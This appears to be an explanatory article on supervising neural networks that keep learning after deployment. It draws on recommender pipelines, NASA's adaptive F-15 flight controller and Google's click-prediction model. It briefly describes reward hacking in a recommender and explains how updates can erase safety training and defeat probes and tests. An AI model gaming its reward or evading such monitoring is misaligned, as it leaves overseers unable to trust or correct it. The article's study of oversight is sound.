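# Human oversight of neural networks that keep learning after deployment

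## What it means for a deployed network to keep learning, and where people can check it

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mainly on a long list of numbers, called weights, that no programmer writes by hand. Each weight sets how strongly one simple unit in the network influences another. Training starts from random weights. A training program gives the network an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this very many times. At intervals it saves a copy of all the weights, called a checkpoint. Engineers test checkpoints, release them to users, and go back to an earlier one when something breaks.

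Most chatbot developers release one checkpoint as a frozen model, whose weights stay the same however many people use it. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news outlet Transformer, points out that telling a chatbot it did a good job has no effect on its weights. Other networks, such as the systems that choose videos and advertisements, update their weights all day on data from the people using them. Nobody reads each change before it takes effect, so the engineers responsible have to judge the network by other means.

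One reason to freeze a network is that new learning can damage old learning. For example, a toy network might predict how many minutes late a bicycle courier will be by adding one weight if it is raining and another if it is rush hour. Both weights start at 10, so it correctly predicts 20 minutes for a wet rush hour. It then trains on a week of data from wet afternoons outside rush hour, when couriers were 15 minutes late. Training raises the rain weight to 15 but doesn't change the rush-hour weight, because none of the new examples involved rush hour. The network's predictions are now correct for those afternoons, but it predicts 25 minutes for a wet rush hour, when couriers are still 20 minutes late. Training on the old and new data together would have produced weights of 15 for rain and 5 for rush hour, which fit both cases.

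In a large network, many skills share the same weights, so training on something new can suddenly erase nearly all of an old skill. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) gives it as the reason current language models are largely static. A model can lose its caution as easily as any other skill. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) notes that the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests is stored in the same weights as everything else, with nothing to protect it. Safety training also benefits from coming after the model has acquired its abilities. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this a last-mover advantage, and learning after release removes it.

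### Why tests before release assume a fixed object

Developers usually train a network, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then deploy it. The test results carry over because users receive the same checkpoint that testers examined. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, call the underlying assumption temporal and user invariance, meaning that a given input leads to the same distribution of possible outputs on any day and for any user. If the weights keep changing, this assumption fails even when nobody has made a mistake. The same problem affects robots. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning robots, a safety claim applies to one specific policy (the network that selects actions), one robot body and one set of operating conditions, and better task performance after an update doesn't re-establish the claim.

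Even when a model is frozen, outsiders mostly have to trust that the model being served is the one that was tested. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or numbered version names, but none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering requests was the one in the safety documents. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has used the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 while the model behind it has gone through several versions. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, an audit of 13 model developers and hosting companies, also found no complete public link between evaluated and served models. Both findings cover only what outsiders can verify, and a company's own engineers may know exactly which checkpoint is running.

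Freezing a network also has a drawback, because the world keeps changing. *Position* (2026), which argues for reinforcement learning systems that keep learning in use (reinforcement learning makes actions followed by high reward more likely), acknowledges the appeal of a fixed policy that engineers can test at length. But it argues that such a policy either degrades or needs people to step in, and that both are risky. There is good evidence that fixed systems degrade, at least in recommendation. In *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used records from ByteDance, the company that owns TikTok, and found that accuracy fell quickly without updates and recovered sharply after one. We can conclude little about safety from this, though, because a person who retrains a network on a schedule and tests it each time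 also keeps it current, only more slowly.

### Three levels of learning after release

Pacchiardi and colleagues classify learning after deployment by where the experience ends up. In-context learning lasts for one session. A chatbot's tenth answer depends on the nine before it, but a new conversation starts without them. Storage-based learning writes to an external store, such as a file of notes about the user, that the system can consult in later sessions. Parameter-based learning changes the system's own parameters, mainly its weights.

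Their notation covers all three. The system draws its output from a distribution p(· | z, x), where x is the input and z is the system's internal state, which experience can change. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a dinner recipe in March and again in June, in the same words. The input x is the same both times, but if the chatbot recorded in April that this person is a vegetarian, z is different and so is the answer. With parameter-based learning, the part of z that changes includes the weights. In a fully frozen system, z keeps its starting value, and the output depends on x alone.

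A model is usually called frozen when its weights are fixed, but it is often part of a system that still learns by keeping notes. A supervisor can open the notes, find a bad line and delete it. If the same mistake were in the weights, someone would have to find and correct it among all the other numbers, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that nobody knows how to do this reliably.

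Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new version releases from their definition because a company decides on each one. In this kind of periodic retraining, a copy of the network trains on collected data while the old checkpoint continues to serve users, and the new checkpoint replaces it after evaluation. When a network learns during use, live interactions routinely change its weights. The two processes form a continuum because a company can shorten the retraining interval from months to minutes. Whether someone can still test an update and reject it before it reaches users matters more than what the process is called.

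At the end of 2026, the well-known chatbots are updated periodically and also have memory features. A language model that edits its own weights was still a laboratory result in November, when The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reported one such experiment and found no independent replication. Cursor, which makes programming tools, has gone further than most by retraining coding models on data from live users several times a day. According to *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), most humanoid robots stop learning when they leave the laboratory, and recent ones that do change update their prompts, memory, reward functions or adapters (small sets of added weights), which are relatively easy to test and undo.

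Recommendation and advertising are the fields where deployed models' weights change throughout the day. *Rec-Distill* (2026) describes how these models generally train in batches on stored data, then on a stream of new interactions. *Monolith* (2022), an account of ByteDance's recommender, already called for copying new weights into service as often as possible.

### The pipeline, step by step

An online training pipeline is a loop that collects live data, turns them into a training signal, updates the weights, checks the result, releases it and monitors what happens. *TAGR* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, uses to select live shopping broadcasts to advertise on a service with more than 400 million daily users.

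At the **collect** stage, the pipeline logs each request, what it showed and what the user did next. A person can read sample rows, count them and look for missing values, but the volume of data limits how much they can check. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes data at Meta that run to several petabytes a day, with tens of thousands of columns. Meta's team first tried an alarm that went off when the share of filled-in values in a column fell by more than 30%, but it gave so many false alarms that engineers silenced it. A later method compared each day's data with many earlier days and grouped related columns. On Instagram data, it roughly doubled the share of alarms that were useful.

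Raw clicks don't define a goal for the network, so engineers write a rule that does. At Kuaishou, the weight of a training example is the product of three factors: how far the user went (entering the broadcast, clicking the cart, ordering), how valuable that user is to advertisers, and how much revenue the advertisement should bring. A person can read this whole rule and dispute it, which is possible with very little else in the pipeline. Less of the reinforcement learning signal is readable, because part of it comes from a reward model, a second network that scores candidate advertisements and learns from the same stream. The reward model learns about user behaviour from real users, but it learns about revenue from another production model's score. A supervisor can pull out the highest-scoring examples and ask whether anyone would want more of them. If not, the network may be moving toward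 reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way its designers did not intend.

**Update.** *Inherit4Rec* (2026) writes the step as C(t+1) = U(C(t); B(t+1)), where the update rule U takes the current checkpoint C(t) and the newest batch of data B(t+1) and returns the next checkpoint. Kuaishou's version alternates between imitating what users did and short bursts of reinforcement learning, since continuous reinforcement learning can destabilise what the network has already learned. Engineers can monitor the error curve and the size of each update, but reading the weights themselves doesn't help. In one ByteDance system, more than 10% of the numbers in the embedding tables, which hold a learned description of each user and item, change within ten minutes. Even a specialist would struggle to tell what a model does from its weights, as Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s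 brains* explains. The article reports a claim that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, recognised from the weights alone that a small network played Pong, but the networks it read were thousands of times smaller than Astra.

At Meta, each retraining job tested the new checkpoint on a small set of examples held back from training, and a checkpoint that passed replaced the old one. Shankar and colleagues point out a flaw in this method. If a bug corrupts the data, it probably corrupts the held-back examples too, and the broken model passes. A release check therefore needs some test material from outside the data stream. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, proposes giving the old and new versions a fixed set of requests and measuring the share on which they make a different decision, such as answering instead of refusing. If 120 decisions out of 10,000 change, the measure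 is 1.2% and a person has 120 cases to read. The measure misses cases where both versions answer but only the new answer is wrong.

Retesting everything isn't realistic for a large model. *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, Kanan, Mundt and colleagues' report of an October 2025 research seminar, says that fully evaluating forgetting takes a prohibitive amount of computation when updates come one after another. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) makes much the same point about robots that act on camera images and spoken instructions, which may lose a safe behaviour without anyone noticing until something fails.

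**Release.** Engineers can test a new version on real requests without showing users its answers, then release it to a small share of users, keeping the old version ready to restore instantly. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes such a set-up for the filters that guard language models. Recommendation systems leave less time for these checks. Yu and colleagues cite industry evidence that an update delay of more than five minutes can measurably reduce use, while copying a tenth of a 200-terabyte model over an ordinary data-centre network already takes 26 minutes. Kuaishou ran a randomised experiment for several weeks on 10% of its traffic, more than 40 million users, and found revenue 16.1% higher than with the previous system. This is strong evidence for the learning arrangement as a whole, but much weaker evidence about any single set of weights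 used during those weeks.

**Monitor.** After release, people watch for drops in performance, for example accuracy 5% below its seven-day average, and engineers on call decide whether to restore an earlier checkpoint. They can trace a fault only if the logs record which version was active. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that without such records, a fault from a bad update can be mistaken for an ordinary limitation of the model. Monitoring also feeds the next round of data collection, and the network influences those data because users can only click on what it showed them. Shankar and colleagues give an example of how an error can continue to affect a model after its cause is fixed. If a new release of the Facebook app breaks the sound, the ranking model retrains on the faulty audio data. When engineers repair the app, the model's performance suffers again because it has adapted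 to the fault.

### Three grounds for confidence

People can base their confidence in a network that keeps learning on limits to what it can do, tests of its behaviour, or inspection of its internals. Changes to the weights affect the reliability of each one differently.

Limits set outside the network hold up best as it learns. If a network sets the heating in an office and separate, ordinary code keeps the result between 16 and 22 degrees, that range holds whatever the network has learned, though people may still be uncomfortable. Engineers can also limit the learning itself by bounding updates so that the system stays within a set distance of the version they tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests bounds of this kind, with a fresh evaluation when a model drifts too far. But this distance is hard to measure. The Rio Times describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra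 edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. That was a deliberate repair, and ordinary training is less targeted, but a rule that counted changed weights would have allowed the edit and would have flagged ByteDance's updates every ten minutes.

Behavioural tests give the most direct evidence, but only about the checkpoint tested. Black-box tests, which look only at a model's visible responses, cannot reliably show whether it will stay aligned (safe and honest, for instance) after a later update. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* supports this with a proof and experiments. Repeating the tests after each update helps, as far as the budget allows. Pacchiardi and colleagues instead propose trajectory evaluation, which tests how behaviour develops over a whole sequence of experiences.

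People inspect the network by examining its internal activity, the numbers its units produce while it works on a particular input. Unlike the weights, this activity doesn't persist from one input to the next. A feature is a pattern in the activity that corresponds to something a person can name, such as French text or a request for something dangerous. Engineers who build recommenders also use "feature" to mean a column of input data.

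A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one property from a network's activity. Researchers record the activity for a few thousand requests, label each request harmless or dangerous, and train the probe to tell the two kinds apart. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the network, though the network may not use it.

A sparse autoencoder can be trained without labels. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of features by reconstructing the first network's activity from as few of them as possible. People or other models then name the features by examining the inputs that activate them. The reconstruction is imperfect, and some features never get a convincing name.

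Inspecting a network's internals could be quick enough to do after every batch of updates, and could detect damage before behaviour changes. If researchers knew which features make a model refuse dangerous requests, they could check those few features after each update instead of trying thousands of prompts. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative makes this case but concedes that current methods assume the network doesn't change. A probe trained on Monday's checkpoint may give wrong readings on Friday's. If the probe stops responding, the network may have lost the property it was trained to detect, or may now represent that property with a different pattern of activity. An engineer can't tell which from the probe alone.

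## A NASA flight controller that learned in the air

In the 2000s, NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project tested a neural network that learned in flight, using a heavily modified F-15 fighter at the Dryden Flight Research Center in California. The second-generation network had 23 weights, and each one multiplied a known input, such as the pilot's roll command. The engineers could therefore read every weight and work out what the network had learned without probes or sparse autoencoders. However, their most detailed analysis came after the flights, and they didn't rely on such analysis to keep the aircraft safe.

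A conventional flight controller contains a fixed model of how the aircraft responds to its control surfaces, which becomes wrong when one of them jams or breaks. To keep a damaged aircraft flyable, NASA wanted a neural network to learn the necessary correction within seconds, too quickly for a person to approve it. The F-15 had an extra pair of small surfaces, called canards, in front of its wings. Software could imitate damage by moving the canards wrongly or by holding one of the stabilators (the horizontal tail surfaces) still. *The NASA F-15 Intelligent Flight Control Systems*, a project summary from before the second-generation flights, explains that no surface would actually fail.

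### A first network with no control over the aircraft

The first generation split the learning into two steps. An algorithm used flight data to estimate aerodynamic derivatives, which measure effects such as how strongly the nose pitches when the wing meets the air at a steeper angle. A network called a dynamic cell structure, which can add units as it learns, then stored the estimates so the controller could recall them in similar flight conditions. The estimates weren't always accurate, so each one had to pass statistical tests before the network trained on it. Engineers also cut the number of estimated derivatives from 26 to 13 because the pilot's inputs moved several surfaces together, which caused problems for the algorithm.

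In the summer of 2003, the team flew this network without connecting it to the controls. It learned during the flight, but its output went only to a recorder and the control room. The controller took its normal derivatives from a separate, fixed network, whose training data described square engine nozzles, although the aircraft had round ones. The team had found this mistake after flights in 1999 and left it in to see whether the learning system would correct it.

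The system did find an error. Williams's *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* compares two runs of the same automated manoeuvre. The estimated correction to the most important pitching derivative was 0.0025 in one run and 0.0024 in the other, which changed the original value by more than 50%. The corrections to another derivative were less consistent, at 0.0017 and 0.0030. When engineers put the corrections into a simulation, the predicted pilot rating improved by more than two points on a ten-point scale.

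This is good evidence about what the system had learned, because its outputs were physical quantities and the engineers already knew that something was wrong with the old values. It is weaker evidence that the system would have controlled the aircraft well, since its output never moved a control surface.

### The control loop and the learning rule

The second generation began flying in early 2006. Its network reacted only to the difference between the motion the pilot asked for and the aircraft's actual motion, without estimating derivatives or trying to identify the damage.

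When the pilot moves the stick, a reference model calculates how a well-behaved aircraft would rotate in response. The controller then runs its built-in model of the aircraft backwards to find the surface movements that should produce this rotation. Sensors measure the actual rotation, and its difference from the reference is the error, x_e. A conventional compensator with fixed settings responds to that error:

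U_dd = K_i ∫x_e dt + K_p x_e + K_d ẋ_e

The three terms respond to the accumulated error, the present error and how fast the error is changing. The network adds a correction of its own:

U_ad = WᵀB_a

Here B_a is the list of inputs and W the list of weights, so the correction is the sum of each input times its weight. Engineers call this design a sigma-pi network, after the symbols for sums and products. A full version also multiplies inputs by one another, but NASA left those products out to keep the number of weights small. Pitch (nose up or down), roll (wings tilting) and yaw (nose left or right) each had a separate network, with seven, six and ten weights respectively.

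Larson, Burken and colleagues, in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, give the learning rule:

Ẇ = −G(Z B_a + L|Z|W)

Ẇ is the rate at which the weights change. Z is a learning signal that the system calculates from the error, G sets the speed of learning, and L sets a damping term that keeps the weights from growing too large. The system applied the rule 80 times a second.

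Suppose a simplified network has one weight, which starts at 0, and a steady input of 1. The aircraft is responding too weakly, so Z is −2. If G and L are both 0.1, the weight initially rises by 0.2 per second, or 0.0025 per update. Damping halves that rate by the time the weight reaches 5 and stops the rise at 10, even if the error remains.

NASA added two further restrictions. Each weight had a maximum and minimum value, and the learning rule ignored errors inside a "dead zone", so that the network wouldn't keep adapting to the small errors of a healthy aircraft. Engineers set the dead zones at 120% of the errors they saw when flying an undamaged aircraft fairly aggressively in the simulator, a choice that later caused trouble.

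### What an error bar can tell a supervisor

A neural network normally outputs a single number with no indication of how reliable it is. Gupta and Schumann's *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers* describes software that calculates an error bar around the F-15 network's output while the network learns. The software uses a Bayesian method, which treats the current weights as the centre of a probability distribution rather than as exactly right, because many slightly different sets of weights would fit the data about as well. The error bar is narrow if all of those sets give nearly the same output.

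The tool assumes that errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and draws a band that should contain the true value with 95% probability. The standard textbook formula for a band of this kind is:

σ² = σ²_noise + gᵀA⁻¹g, with the band at y ± 1.96σ

The output is y, and σ²_noise is the scatter that would remain even with perfect weights. The vector g lists how much the output changes for a small change in each weight, and the matrix A measures how tightly the data constrain the weights. The formula also assumes a roughly normal distribution over the weights and an output that changes in proportion to small changes in them. A plain weighted sum meets the second condition exactly.

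With one weight, a noise variance of 1 and A equal to 4, an input of 1 gives σ² = 1.25 and a band of ±2.2. An input of 10 gives σ² = 26 and a band of ±10. The band is wider because an error in the weight changes the output more when the input is large. More data would increase A and narrow the band.

Gupta, Guenther and colleagues tried the tool in NASA's F-15 simulator, at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75 (three-quarters of the speed of sound). The band was narrow in normal flight. Then a simulated canard failed, the pilot moved the stick back and forth, and the band widened substantially. It was much narrower during the pilot's later commands, although the network was still adapting.

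Gupta and Schumann ran three other simulations, one with a healthy aircraft and two with a surface stuck at different angles. The band was much wider in the two failures. The worse failure brought the aircraft close to its stability limit, and the network's output also swung in large waves. The tool could therefore distinguish mild from severe trouble, at least in simulation. *Performance Monitoring and Assessment of Neuro-Adaptive Controllers for Aerospace Applications* describes a plan to pass this kind of information to the pilot.

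An error bar shows how well the data determine the network's output. It doesn't show what relationship the network has learned, or whether acting on it is good for the aircraft. The error bars could be narrow even if the network had learned a correction that steadies the nose but makes the wings harder to control. The 95% figure also depends on assumptions that are less likely to hold after a sudden failure, because data from before the failure no longer describe the aircraft accurately.

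Other researchers built two related checks for the same project. One was a novelty detector, which learned a boundary around ordinary flight data and raised an alarm when data entering the network fell outside it. The usual method of calculating such a boundary takes time proportional to n³ for n examples, which is too slow to use in flight. The researchers reduced this to n^(3/2) log n by splitting the data and combining the results. For 10,000 examples, that means roughly ten million steps instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors.

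They also developed a validity index for the first-generation network, which scored how far to trust each output, using statistics that the system collected as it adapted. In their experiments, the index correctly identified regions where the network fitted poorly because it had seen little data or hadn't learned enough. A supervisor with all three tools would know when the network was in unfamiliar conditions and when its answers were uncertain, but would still have to look at the weights to find out what it was doing.

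### What made the flights acceptable

Burken and Larson (2009), in *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results*, explain that NASA's team verified the system by limiting the signals that the network's computer could send. The safety case therefore didn't depend on the network learning the right thing. The team had also tried to prove stability with Lyapunov methods, which involve finding an energy-like quantity that cannot keep growing, but the result was "not conclusive". Larson and colleagues, however, cite a Lyapunov proof that the tracking error and the network's weights stay within bounds. The two accounts may be compatible, because a proof about idealised equations can be correct without showing that a real aircraft, with delays in its computers and a structure that bends, will remain safe.

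The network ran on a single research computer, while the main flight control system had four redundant channels. Engineers assumed that the research computer might at any moment command a hardover, in which a control surface swings hard in one direction and stays there. Protection against a hardover would therefore cover broken hardware, a programming mistake or a badly chosen network weight.

The flight computers switched the network off if the aircraft left a permitted range of conditions, such as altitudes of 15,000 to 35,000 feet or speeds of Mach 0.55 to 0.95. In the simulator, this was too slow. After a simulated pitch hardover, the computers disconnected the network at 6 g (six times the force of gravity), but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g.

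The team therefore added a "floating limiter", which restricted how far the network's command could move in one direction within a short time. The command could change at full speed inside a window, and the window followed it slowly. If the command stayed at the edge of the window, the limiter held it to the slower speed and sent a signal to stop the learning. After a tenth of a second in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll and yaw, the aircraft went back to its conventional controller. With the limiter on, the same simulated hardover peaked at about 2.3 g.

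Engineers also checked whether a hardover could damage the airframe. They simulated each manoeuvre repeatedly, inserting the hardover half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre needed 40 runs. They generally approved a manoeuvre for flight only if the predicted load stayed within 80% of the structure's design limit. The remaining 20% allowed for errors in the load model and uncertainty about the learning algorithm.

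During flights, staff in the control room could see every weight on a moving chart and in a table. A flight limit turned red on the screen when the aircraft exceeded it. Pilots chose the network and the simulated failure from a cockpit display. By watching the weights, engineers can catch slow changes that don't yet affect how the aircraft flies. In one simulator test of a later version, four yaw weights kept growing throughout. They stayed well below 1 and caused only a slight yaw when the network disconnected, so the engineers accepted the result.

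Burken and Larson report that the floating limiter disconnected the network 14 times. Some of these may have been false alarms, since in simulations of the most severe failures the limiter sometimes triggered almost as soon as the network was on. False alarms are tolerable in an experiment with a working conventional controller in reserve. They would be more serious on an aircraft that was actually damaged, because the conventional controller might not be able to handle the damage.

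### Mixed results in flight

Before the flights, the project summary reported that handling improved notably in piloted simulations. The US Congress had also set the project a milestone, which was to improve the handling of a "failed" aircraft by one full level. The levels come from the Cooper-Harper scale, on which a pilot rates a task from 1 (excellent) to 10 (loss of control). Ratings of 1 to 3 count as satisfactory.

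Two pilots flew in close formation with another aircraft while the software held the left stabilator still. With no failure and no network, both gave precise formation-keeping a 2. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, list these ratings for the same task with the failure:

| Stabilator position | Pilot | Network off | Network on |
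|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (trim) | A | 5, then 3 on a later date | 3 |
| Normal (trim) | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −2° from trim | A | 3 | 2 |
| −2° from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −4° from trim | A | 3 | 3 |
| −4° from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

The network brought no consistent improvement, partly because the pilots were learning too. Pilot A's rating improved from 5 to 3 between two flights with the network off. The pilots had unconsciously begun to move the stick diagonally, which cancelled some of the unwanted roll and left the network less to correct. The diagonal movement also made pitch and roll rise and fall together, which may have affected what the network learned.

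The two ratings of 7 were more worrying. Pilot B had experienced a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections get out of step with the aircraft and keep it rocking. To find the cause, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes took the weights from the end of each flight, held them constant in a mathematical model of the aircraft, and changed them one at a time. In the −2° case, the largest contributor was WQ4, a weight in the pitch network that fed roll commands into pitch control and had reached 0.33. When they set WQ4 to zero, the modelled roll response looked normal again. But WQ4 had also reduced unwanted pitching when the pilot rolled.

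A better repair was to strengthen WP1, a weight in the roll network, from −0.15 to −0.5. This restored the roll response with no apparent drawback. The network hadn't made this change itself because the roll errors stayed below the dead zone's threshold even while the aircraft was rocking, so the learning rule for WP1 received no error.

The engineers could explain the fault with two weights and one badly chosen setting, but they couldn't have predicted it from the weights alone. WQ4 was also fairly high in pilot B's −4° flight, but there WP1 offset it and the aircraft didn't oscillate. The engineers needed a good model of the aircraft to see how the weights worked together, and the pilot's ratings to know which flights to investigate.

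Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, found a more basic design fault. Some of the network's inputs contained the compensator's output, which the system calculated from the same error that drove learning. The input and the learning signal therefore usually had the same sign, so the weight tended to grow in only one direction. A delay of 50 to 63 milliseconds between the network and the flight computer also caused errors that no correction could remove. As the weight grew in response to these errors, the controls became more sensitive and the aircraft began to oscillate, which produced more error for the network to learn from.

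The redesign, Generation 2a, removed that input. It had one dead zone for each axis, and the one for roll was set at an error of 2 degrees per second. It learned more slowly during abrupt manoeuvres and shrank every weight slightly at each update. It also used the aircraft's sideways slip to control yaw. With the stabilator jammed at its normal position, the average rating for precise formation flying was 4 without a network, 5 with the original one and 3 with the redesign. That put the rating back in the satisfactory range, but Burken and colleagues note that a definitive rating would need more data. In a test of banking from side to side, the largest roll-rate error fell from about 14 degrees per second without a network to 7 with Generation 2a.

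The original second-generation network did better with canard failures, which make the aircraft less stable in pitch. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports that in the most severe failure flown both with and without the network, the control response could weaken by about 18% without it and 44% with it before the aircraft went unstable.

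However, those figures describe the network at one stage of its learning, and its weights didn't settle. When the pilot repeated a test that involved moving the stick faster and faster, the weights changed again and one of them hit its limit. The aircraft then followed the reference model more closely, but it had less margin against instability at high frequencies, and further learning in the same direction might eventually have made the structure vibrate. The learning rule contained no measure of stability, so it could react only once the aircraft was already oscillating. Bosworth could calculate the margins only by treating the weights as fixed at their average over the manoeuvre, a choice described in the report as somewhat arbitrary. Calculations with weights from other moments suggested that this was a reasonable approximation.

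### Certification and recent verification work

Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024) reported in *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* that the US Federal Aviation Administration had never certified an adaptive flight controller for use in national airspace. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency had published guidance on machine learning, but it covered only systems that assist people or work with them, not more autonomous ones such as a controller that learns to fly a damaged aircraft by itself. Konatala and colleagues list several obstacles to certification, including the difficulty of proving stability, the lack of effective monitoring tools, and the absence of agreed specifications for such controllers.

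Their own controller, which uses reinforcement learning, flew on a Cessna Citation II, a small business jet used as a research aircraft in the Netherlands. They describe the flights as the first of their kind on an aircraft in this certification category. The controller updates a simple model of the aircraft's response 1,000 times a second and trains its control policy 20 times a second. In sequential learning, it learns the model and freezes it, then trains the policy and freezes that, so it is trained in the air but no longer learning when it flies the test. In continuous learning, both the model and the policy keep updating after the first 20 seconds.

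The theory offers few guarantees for such a system, so the team searched for simulated aircraft that the controller would handle badly. An optimisation program varied the aircraft's balance, inertia and aerodynamics within set ranges until it found the combination with which the controller performed worst. The engineers then adjusted the controller's learning settings to cope with that aircraft. Their full procedure repeats these two steps until the search finds no more unacceptable cases, then tests the controller on many random variations.

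This is a better test of a learning controller than checking one set of weights, because the controller has to learn again in each simulated aircraft. But it covers only the ranges the engineers choose. In the Citation search, the effectiveness of the elevator (the surface that controls pitch) varied by up to 10%, while the jammed stabilator on NASA's F-15 halved the effect of a pitch command.

The team set 15 requirements for the controller and tested it against 11 of them, including stable learning over long manoeuvres and an explainable learning process. The four they didn't test were coping with turbulence, the quality of the controller's response, handling qualities, and adapting to an engine failure. They lowered the flaps and landing gear as a mild substitute for damage, which changes how the aircraft responds.

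## Google's advertising models and the charts built to supervise them

NASA's engineers could watch all 23 of their network's weights during a flight. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes a much larger model that Google was running, which had billions of weights and learned continuously from clicks on search advertisements. It had only one layer, so it wasn't a deep network. It multiplied each input by one weight, or coefficient, and added up the results. Each coefficient therefore still had a meaning of its own, but there were too many for anyone to read them all. Google's engineers supervised the model mainly by measuring its errors on different kinds of searches and displaying them in a chart.

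The model estimated the chance that someone who had typed a particular search would click on a particular ad. Google combined this estimate with advertisers' bids in an auction that decided which ads to show, in what order and at what price. Google earned money only when someone clicked, so it had an interest in accurate estimates.

### One prediction and one update

The model's inputs included the words in the search, the words in the ad and the user's country. Most of them work like switches, with a value of 1 if present and 0 if absent. There were billions of possible inputs, but only a few hundred were present in a typical example. The model calculated the chance of a click, p, as

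p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

Here w·x is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its coefficient. This sum is the log-odds of a click, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of a click divided by the chance of no click. A 2% chance of a click corresponds to log-odds of −3.89.

Once the user had clicked or moved on, the training program adjusted each coefficient:

change in w_i = −η_i (p − y) x_i

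The outcome y is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, and η_i is the learning rate for that coefficient. Suppose an ad has only three inputs, all equal to 1, and the model predicts a 2% chance of a click. The user clicks, so p − y is −0.98. If the learning rates are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, the coefficients rise by 0.098, 0.0098 and 0.00098. This raises the log-odds to −3.78, so the model will predict 2.2% the next time it gets the same inputs.

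Without a click, p − y would have been 0.02 and the prediction would have fallen only to 1.996%. One click therefore cancels out 49 non-clicks. This is the right balance if the true click rate is 2%, because 49 out of every 50 users don't click.

The learning rates differ because the model has more experience with some inputs than with others. Each rate is roughly α/√n_i, where α is a constant that engineers choose and n_i grows as the model trains on examples containing that input. In slides about the system, McMahan and colleagues compare a million English searches in the US, for which a suitable rate would be about 0.001, with 100 Icelandic searches in Iceland, for which it would be about 0.1. With one shared rate, either the model would learn too slowly about Iceland or its US predictions would swing wildly. Separate rates reduced one measure of error by 11.2%, and Google considered 1%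 a large improvement at the time.

Google's full algorithm, FTRL-Proximal, also set the coefficients of uninformative inputs to exactly zero. In some of the models, half of the distinct inputs appeared only once in billions of examples. A simpler method, which ignored an input until it had appeared a certain number of times, needed about three times as many non-zero coefficients to reach the same accuracy.

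### Testing on each example before training on it

The model had to make a prediction before it could learn from an example, so Google's engineers saved those predictions and compared them with what users did. This method, called progressive validation, tests the model on every example before training on it, so engineers don't need to set any data aside. Google calculated the results hourly, both overall and for separate countries, search topics and page layouts.

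Progressive validation tests the model under nearly the same conditions as real use, since the model predicts each example before training on it. However, it relies on the same data stream as the training, a weakness Meta's held-back examples shared. If a logging fault deleted half of all clicks, the model would learn to predict half as many, and its predictions would soon match the faulty records.

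Error scores also depend on the click rate as well as the model's accuracy. One of Google's measures, log loss, is −ln(p) when the user clicks and −ln(1 − p) when the user doesn't, where p is the predicted probability of a click. If the true click rate is 2%, a model that always predicts 2% has an average loss of about 0.10. If the true rate is 50%, a model that always predicts 50% has an average loss of 0.69, seven times as high, even though both models are as accurate as possible. Click rates vary by country and time of day, so engineers compared each new model with a baseline on exactly the same examples and looked at the percentage difference.

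Google also checked calibration, or whether predicted click rates matched observed ones. If the model predicts 2% for 10,000 ads, about 200 of them should get a click. When predictions were consistently too high or too low, a separate step corrected them. One version replaced each prediction p with γp^κ, with γ and κ fitted to past data. A more flexible version, which fitted a curve that could only rise, did much better for very high and very low predictions. But good calibration isn't enough for choosing between ads. If half the ads have a true click rate of 1% and half have 3%, a model that predicts 2% for all of them is perfectly calibrated on average but can't distinguish the two groups.

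### A cheap measure of uncertainty

Engineers also wanted to know how much to trust an individual prediction. A standard confidence interval would have required inverting a matrix with billions of rows, which was impossible at this scale. McMahan and colleagues instead used numbers that the training program already stored:

u(x) = α Σ x_i / √n_i

This uncertainty score is the sum of the learning rates of the inputs that are present. If no input is larger than 1, one more example can change the log-odds by at most this amount. For the ad with three inputs, the score is 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.111, and the click changed the log-odds by 0.109. An ad whose inputs were all familiar would have a much lower score.

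To test the score, the team needed to know the true click rates, which real data don't contain. They trained one model on real data, treated its predictions as the true rates and generated artificial clicks from them. They then trained a second model, with slightly different inputs, on those clicks. Its errors were larger where the uncertainty score was higher. The score worked about as well as training 32 models on random samples of the data and measuring how much their predictions differed, and it took far less computation.

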